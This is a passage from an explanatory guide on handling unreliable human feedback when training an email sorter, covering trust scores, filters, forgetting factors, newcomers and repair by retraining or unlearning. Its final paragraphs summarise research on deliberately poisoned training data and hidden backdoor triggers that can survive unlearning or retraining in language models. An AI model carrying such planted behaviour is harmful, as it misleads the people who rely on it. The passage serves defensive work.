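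If the team instead stores all the emails and makes many passes through them every round, the sorter could memorise wrong labels in the first round. Shortening the burn-in period from four rounds to two wouldn't prevent this, so the team would have to limit the passes within each round, using one of the rules above.

The type of learner also matters. The naive Bayes classifier in Lockhart and colleagues' experiment counts words, and counting the same emails again would not change their relative weight. It doesn't start memorising individual labels later in training, so the warm-up studies can't explain why a burn-in period of three stages seemed to help in that experiment.

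New feedback offers one way to detect memorisation. As in PRUNE, the sorter makes its predictions before it trains on the answers, so the team can compare how often it agrees with new labels and with stored ones. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect sorter would agree with only about 80% of them. If the sorter agrees with 95% of the stored labels it has trained on but only 70% of the new ones, it has probably memorised many errors.

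### Choosing a length in practice

No one has tested these signals as a way to end a burn-in period, so the procedure below is adapted from warm-up research. Before collecting feedback, the team verifies some emails from every category and keeps them out of training. It also sets aside a few hundred ordinary emails, which need no labels, to track how much the predictions change. After each round, the team saves a copy of the sorter and plots the following signals.

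| Signal | A good sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on verified emails, by category | It has levelled off, and no category is far behind | Types of email missing from the verified set |
| Agreement with new labels before training on them | It has levelled off | Errors that the sorter shares with its sources |
| Agreement with stored labels after training | It stays close to agreement with new labels | Errors that the sorter shares with its sources |
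| Share of the unlabelled emails whose predicted category changed | It has fallen and stays low | Wrong rules that the sorter has learned consistently |

Accuracy on verified emails should carry the most weight, because it is the only one of these signals that compares the sorter's answers with the correct ones. Even so, if the sorter is right 80% of the time, its score on 100 verified emails will typically be off by about four percentage points, and by about eight on the 25 in one category. The team should therefore look for a change that lasts two or three rounds rather than react to a single small drop. The other signals can warn of trouble between checks, but good readings on them alone don't justify starting to filter.

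The team should also set a maximum burn-in length in advance, or it may keep waiting for a sorter that isn't improving. In the Newsgroups setting, a sorter with 50% accuracy needs about four rounds to collect enough judgments of each source, so four rounds would be a reasonable limit. If the sorter is still below 50% accuracy by then, more of the same feedback may not help, and the team should look for a missing category or a shared misconception.

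#### Replaying the feedback

Once the team has a log of several rounds, it can test other burn-in lengths by replaying the feedback. The log needs to include every email with its answer, source and round, even if the filter rejected the answer.

1. Start from a fresh copy of the sorter, trained only on the seed set.
2. Choose a length, such as zero, one, two, four or six rounds.
3. Feed in the logged answers in their original order, accepting everything for the chosen number of rounds and filtering after that.
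4. Measure the final sorter's accuracy on verified emails that played no part in training or in the earlier decisions.
5. Repeat this for each length, and several times with the emails reshuffled between rounds, to see how much the results vary by luck.

Suppose average accuracy is 71% with no burn-in period, 83% with two rounds, 84% with four and 82% with six, and that repeated runs usually differ by two points. The team should choose two rounds, because the small gain from four could easily be chance and a shorter period lets in less unexamined feedback. Testing zero rounds also provides the comparison that Lockhart and colleagues did not report, and may show that the team doesn't need a burn-in period.

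A replay can't fully reproduce what would have happened. The log records how people responded to the sorter running at the time, and someone who tends to accept the suggested label might have answered differently if the sorter had suggested another. In the mailbox, the sorter's prediction also determines who receives each email. Replays are more reliable if people chose a category before seeing the prediction and received emails at random. The result may not apply to a new team with different sources, but it is a better starting point than a number of passes taken from an image dataset.

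#### When the learner and the evidence count disagree

The sorter may be ready before the team has enough judgments of every source. If its accuracy is steady, the team can start filtering the sources with long records and keep accepting feedback from the others. If its accuracy has begun to fall, the team should return to the best saved copy and store new feedback instead of training on it, so that the sorter stops learning errors. The team should keep scoring people's answers during this time to gather more evidence about the sources.

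Each source can also reach its planned number of judgments while the sorter is still weak. Suppose the team planned for the sorter to be right 50% of the time, but verified emails show it is right only 35% of the time. By the earlier bound, the team would need about six times as many judgments from each source. It should leave the filter off and add verified examples in the categories where the sorter does worst. If the burn-in has already reached its maximum length, the team can test people with gold questions instead, since a filter based on this sorter could easily reject the most reliable person on the team.

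## Filtering, re-testing and repairing after the burn-in period

After the burn-in period, the team must decide what to do with each person's feedback. The same trust scores can lead to very different decisions, depending on the filter.

The table below applies four filters to five staff members. The scores come from the earlier formula for expected agreement, assuming that the sorter is right 85% of the time and that everyone spreads their errors evenly over the wrong categories.

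| Source | Trust score | Threshold of 0.3 | Above the mean (0.47) | Soft weight | Soft weight with inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.85 | Accept | Accept | 1 | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.77 | Accept | Accept | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Right half the time | 0.45 | Accept | Reject | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Random | 0.25 | Reject | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0.05 | Reject | Reject | 0 | Rule out the label given |

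The soft weight is (score − 0.25)/0.6, which is a source's margin over chance divided by a perfect source's margin, or zero if that is negative. The filters differ most on the colleague who is right half the time. The threshold accepts all her labels at full weight, the mean rule discards them, and the soft weight counts each one as a third of a label.

A score of 0.45 could also belong to someone who swaps "Tech failure" and "Access request" but gets the other two categories right. If the team scored each category separately, this person would get 0.85 on two of them and 0.05 on the other two. The team could then swap the confused labels back and use all of this person's labels. None of the four filters can make this correction, because they have only one score per person.

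Inverting a source's answers requires good evidence that the source is wrong. With four categories, an inverted answer can only rule a label out. A random source has about one chance in a thousand of matching the sorter three times or fewer in 47 answers, so luck rarely explains a score near 0.05. But a reliable person would score just as badly in a category that the sorter gets wrong, and inverting their answers would turn correct labels into errors. The team should verify a few of the source's answers before inverting any, even if it uses a method like Hosseini and colleagues' signed trust, which learns during training whose answers to reverse.

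### Why the mean rule rejects good sources

Lockhart and colleagues use a mean rule that accepts only people who score strictly above the average. Since not everyone can be above average, the rule rejects at least one person from every pool, however good they all are.

Suppose five perfect colleagues each label 47 emails, and the sorter is right 85% of the time. Luck typically moves each score by about 0.05, so each person has roughly an even chance of falling below the average. The team would lose about half its correct labels. Because each score covers a person's whole record, the same unlucky people could stay excluded for several rounds. If the sorter were perfect too, all five would score 1, and the rule would reject everyone because nobody would be above the average.

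A single bad source lowers the average by only a fraction of the gap between its score and the others, so good sources can still fall below the average by chance. If four people have an expected score of 0.85 and a fifth has 0.45, the average is 0.77, only 0.08 below the good scores. After one round of 47 answers, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one of the four good people scores below the average. In a pool of fifty with one bad source, the margin shrinks to 0.008.

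The midpoint cut-off described earlier avoids this problem. If the team doesn't know the sorter's accuracy well enough to set one, it can keep the mean rule but reject people only when their whole confidence interval is below the average.

### Keeping a bad source or losing a good one

Stricter filters let in fewer bad sources but reject more good ones. The balance depends on what kind of mistakes the bad sources make.

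With four reliable people and one who answers at random, 85% of labels are correct and each wrong category gets 5%. Keeping the random person barely affects what the sorter learns, but removing a reliable one loses a fifth of the feedback. A team that suspects someone of answering at random can therefore wait for more evidence before removing them.

Keeping a confused person and rejecting a reliable one are both more serious mistakes when three people are reliable and two swap the same categories. In those categories, 60% of the labels are correct. Rejecting one confused person raises that share to 75%, but rejecting one reliable person lowers it to 50%, and the sorter could then learn either the correct labels or the swapped ones.

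If the team can put rough costs on the two mistakes, it should reject a source when

chance that the source is bad > cost of losing a good source ÷ (cost of losing a good source + cost of keeping a bad one).

If keeping a bad source does three times as much harm as losing a good one, the team should reject any source with more than a 25% chance of being bad. If it does a quarter as much harm, the threshold is 80%.

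### When the mix of work distorts the scores

A trust score also depends on which items a person has labelled. In Lockhart and colleagues' Reuters collection, 2,847 of the 6,103 articles are about company earnings and 1,609 are about acquisitions. Someone who labelled these two categories perfectly but got every article in the other eight wrong would still agree with a perfect learner 73% of the time, and so would score higher than someone who is right 70% of the time in every category.

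Averaging the ten category scores corrects the ranking, giving 0.20 to the first person and 0.70 to the second. But rare categories make this average unstable. The collection contains only two articles about corn, so one mistake could change someone's corn score from 1 to 0.5. The team could leave such categories out of the average until it has more answers.

Difficult items cause a similar distortion. Suppose the sorter is right on 95% of easy emails and 60% of hard ones. A perfect colleague whose work is 80% hard emails would score 0.67, while a colleague who is right 80% of the time and gets 80% easy emails would score 0.71. Assigning emails at random would even out the mix of easy and hard emails. Otherwise, the team can compare each colleague's score with what a perfect person would get on the same mix. The first colleague's score equals that benchmark, while the second's is well below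 his benchmark of 0.88.

### How a rejection becomes permanent

Some systems update trust scores using only the feedback they accept. A rejected person's score then never changes again, so she stays excluded even if her work improves or the original decision was wrong.

PRUNE keeps scoring the sources it has rejected, but this doesn't help if the learner keeps repeating the mistakes those sources would have corrected. A long record can also be slow to change. Suppose a perfect colleague labels 47 emails while the sorter is right 35% of the time, and the sorter then improves to 85%. If the team uses the mean of the Beta distribution as her trust score, she would need about 113 more answers to reach 0.70.

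The team should therefore keep scoring rejected people and store their answers in case it reinstates them. It should also re-test them at intervals with fresh gold questions. Gold questions are a better re-test than agreement with the sorter, whose mistakes may have caused the rejection. They are also the only new evidence the team will get about someone it has stopped sending emails.

### Letting old evidence fade

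The team can also give old answers less weight. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, do this for online markets with a forgetting factor f between 0 and 1. Each time a rating arrives, the system updates its totals of good and bad ratings:

new total = f × old total + latest rating.

The latest rating adds 1 to either the good or the bad total. The score is then (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), as before. With f = 1, older ratings keep their full weight.

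In one of Jøsang and Ismail's examples, 25 good ratings are followed by 25 bad ones. The table gives the scores for the same sequence, with right and wrong answers in place of good and bad ratings.

| Forgetting factor | Score after 25 right answers | Wrong answers needed to fall below 0.5 | Score after 25 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 26 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.19 |

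A lower factor makes scores react faster but bases each one on less evidence. With a factor of 0.7, even a perfect source would fall below 0.5 after two disagreements in a row, which happens about once every 50 answers when the sorter is right 85% of the time. A factor of 0.98 gives steadier scores because the totals build up to the equivalent of 50 answers. With that factor, the perfect colleague who started with the weak sorter would reach 0.70 after 47 more answers instead of 113.

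In this scheme, evidence fades only when new ratings arrive, so someone who gets no more work keeps the same score. If evidence faded with time instead, a rejection could expire. For example, a person with 10 agreements and 30 disagreements scores 0.26. If the team halves both totals every month, the score rises towards 0.5 and passes a threshold of 0.3 after three months, when the person is due for a new trial.

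Some websites use a fixed window instead. Gkorou and colleagues mention that eBay and eLance allow histories of one or six months. A short window means everyone has to keep behaving well, but in some systems it also deletes useful information about people with long, good records.

### Sources that change

A forgetting factor gives all old evidence less weight, whether or not the source has changed. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) instead model the possibility of change directly. In their simulations, a source of unknown quality suggests what a software agent should do next.

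The agent considers five types of source, with rationality values λ of 0 (random), 1, 2, 5 and 10 (nearly perfect). The chance that a source suggests an action is proportional to exp(λ × the action's value). If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, a source with λ = 0 suggests each a third of the time. With λ = 1, it suggests the best action 67% of the time and the worst 9% of the time.

After each suggestion, the agent updates its belief about the source in two steps:

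1. It multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have made the suggestion, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
2. It allows for a 5% chance that the source has just changed type, and divides that chance equally among the other four types.

After the second step, every type has a probability of at least 1.25%. The agent therefore never rules out that a good source has become bad, and it needs less evidence to revise its estimate.

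Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this in Tag, a game where an agent has to catch a moving opponent. When the suggestions got worse partway through, the agent that allowed for change soon recovered nearly all its performance, while an agent that assumed a fixed type took much longer.

Expecting change could lower the agent's score when the source was stable. In one version of the game, the agent had to ask for each suggestion. With a random source, the agent that assumed a fixed type soon stopped asking, averaging 0.33 requests per game and scoring −11.28 points. The agent that allowed for change kept asking, averaging 5.75 requests and scoring −12.64. An agent that never asked scored −10.77. With the best source, the two agents that could ask scored almost the same (−7.06 and −7.17).

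A 5% chance of change at every step is also high for games of about 32 steps. Without new suggestions, the agent would forget most of what it knew about a source within a single game. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest a lower rate, or linking changes to events such as a new operator or new hardware. The support team could similarly shorten everyone's record when the definition of a category changes, because an answer that was right last month may now be wrong.

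These results only partly apply to the mailbox. The agent had its own observations of the game and had computed the value of each action in advance, so bad suggestions could not corrupt the standard it used to judge them. Bad feedback can corrupt the sorter's standard, because the sorter learns it from the same people it judges.

### Sources that behave well until trusted

Some sources earn trust in order to misuse it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

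The team should therefore keep checking people who have earned a high score. It can keep mixing gold questions into their work and compare their recent scores with their long-term average. It should also look separately at the emails where a wrong label would do the most harm, since someone can label hundreds of routine emails correctly and still get those wrong. For markets, Jøsang and Ismail similarly suggest giving more weight to ratings from valuable transactions, so that nobody can earn a reputation on trivial ones. Capping how many labels one person can contribute to a category will contain the damage if all these checks fail.

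### Newcomers

The sorter may already be accurate when someone new joins, in which case it no longer needs unfiltered feedback to improve. The team can give each newcomer a separate trial period and store their answers until the trial ends. By the earlier calculation, about 12 answers can be enough if the sorter is 85% accurate. The team should compare newcomers with existing staff only on the same recent rounds.

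A newcomer could also start with a score based on similar people. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2010) propose this for software agents in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes*. When an agent has little direct evidence about a new partner, it generalises from partners it knows. For example, if earlier graduates of the same training course agreed with the sorter 80% of the time, the support team could start a new graduate's record at 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones.

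The size of this credit matters as much as the score. If the newcomer actually agrees with the sorter only 45% of the time, the score would fall to 0.51 after 47 answers. If the team had started with 80 right and 20 wrong, the score would still be 0.69 after the same 47 answers.

Judging people by their group can also be unfair and self-fulfilling. Şensoy and colleagues (2014) found that, in a repeated game where two players choose whether to cooperate, one player's bias can give the other a reason to stop cooperating. A newcomer who learns that the filter will discount her answers might likewise take less care over them. Burnett and colleagues (2013) report that their approach can also help agents detect unwanted bias in the opinions they receive. A low credit, or a neutral start with a few gold questions, limits the harm from a wrong generalisation.

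#### Returning under a new name

In a public system, a rejected source may be able to open a new account and start again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem with a game in which players meet at random. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. Permanent names give everyone a reason to cooperate, because the other players can punish anyone who cheats. But if players can change names freely and others cooperate with newcomers, a player can cheat, take the 2 points, change names and do it again.

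Friedman and Resnick prove that when a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first. Distrust of newcomers is therefore an unavoidable drawback of letting players change their names freely.

A trial period that accepts all of a newcomer's feedback gives rejected sources a reason to open new accounts. If the trial lasts 30 answers, a rejected source can put 30 more bad labels into training with each new account. Storing the answers until the trial ends removes this advantage, but it also delays honest newcomers' feedback.

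Friedman and Resnick also consider charging an entry fee, which makes it safer to trust newcomers but keeps out people who have little to gain from joining. Another option is an anonymous certificate that each person can get only once per community, so that they keep one reputation there without revealing their real name. These measures are less necessary for a company mailbox, because staff can't easily change their identities.

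### Repairing the learner after finding a bad source

Rejecting a bad source stops new damage, but the sorter has already learned from the old labels. To undo this, the team can use saved copies of the sorter and the same log as for comparing burn-in lengths, which records who gave each label and when:

1. Go back to the last copy from before the bad source's first label.
2. Replay the later feedback in order, without that source.
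3. In each round, have the sorter predict the categories before it trains on the labels, and recalculate everyone else's trust scores from these predictions.
4. Apply the filter again with the new scores, adding back stored answers from people it had wrongly rejected.
5. Test the result on verified emails, especially of the types that the bad source got wrong.

The third step is necessary because the old scores came from comparing people with a damaged sorter. In the earlier example, three of five people were confused. Suppose each of the five labelled 20 tech failures during the burn-in period. If gold questions exposed only one confused person, removing that person's labels would leave 40 correct labels and 40 wrong ones. If they exposed two, there would be 40 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, and the retrained sorter would recognise tech failures. Its labels would then match the third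 confused person's on only half of all emails, so the filter could drop that person without any more gold questions.

In Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, the team can remove someone's labels from the naive Bayes sorter without retraining it, by subtracting that person's share of the word counts. But the team would still have to replay the filter's decisions, because the bad labels affected whose feedback the filter accepted.

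#### Removing data without full retraining

Retraining a large neural network from scratch can take a lot of computation. *Machine unlearning* means trying to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model with less computation. *Forget or Fine-tune* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five such methods on image classifiers trained with some wrong labels. Each method was given a list of the wrong labels and ten further passes of training.

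The table shows some of their results on 310,009 photographs of food, about 20% of them with wrong labels.

| Repair | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | – |
| Push the network away from the wrong labels | 71.2% | 9 |
| Train further on the remaining data only | 72.8% | 36 |
| Also train on the bad examples with random labels | 73.1% | 41 |
| Retrain from the beginning without the bad examples | 74.2% | 422 |

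The best low-compute method gave about three fifths of the improvement that full retraining did, in a tenth of the time. Santana and Cordeiro ran each method only once on this dataset, so small differences between methods mean little.

In a test with ten categories, 40% of labels wrongly named a similar-looking category. Of the errors tested, these were the most like a confused source's. Further training on the remaining data raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%, close to the 93.3% from full retraining. This is encouraging for the mailbox, where continuing to train on clean feedback might repair most of the damage.

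Discarding data can also do harm. In another test, the researchers replaced 60% of the training images with pictures that belonged to none of the ten categories and gave these pictures arbitrary labels. The network reached 95.1% accuracy when trained with them, but only 91.0% when retrained without them. The researchers suggest that the unrelated images helped the network learn useful features. Similarly, a bad source's emails may be worth keeping if someone can relabel them.

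The team may not know which labels are wrong. Santana and Cordeiro found that correcting even a quarter of the wrong labels helped, and that accuracy rose as they identified more. They did not test what happens when good labels are mistakenly flagged as wrong. This matters when the team removes a whole source, because someone who confuses two categories may have labelled the others correctly.

Results are worse for deliberate manipulation. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the team has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Full retraining can also fail. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that if some poisoned examples remain in the data, retraining can teach the new model the same hidden trigger. With a log of sources, the team can find everything that a known bad source contributed,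 but not its accomplices or other accounts.

Unlearning may fail even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which unlearning methods were given exactly the poisoned examples and often failed to remove the planted behaviour. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), summarising research on the same problem, says that traces of the attack remain in the model's internal representations. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied with the type and setting of the attack. In one test, a method maintained accuracy with 2,500 deliberately mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

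Santana and Cordeiro measured overall accuracy, which can recover while a narrow fault remains, so their better results are compatible with these failures. If a bad source mislabelled every email about one supplier, the sorter could score well on a general test and still misfile all of them. After a quick repair, the team should therefore test the sorter on exactly the kinds of email the source got wrong, and retrain it from a clean copy if it fails.
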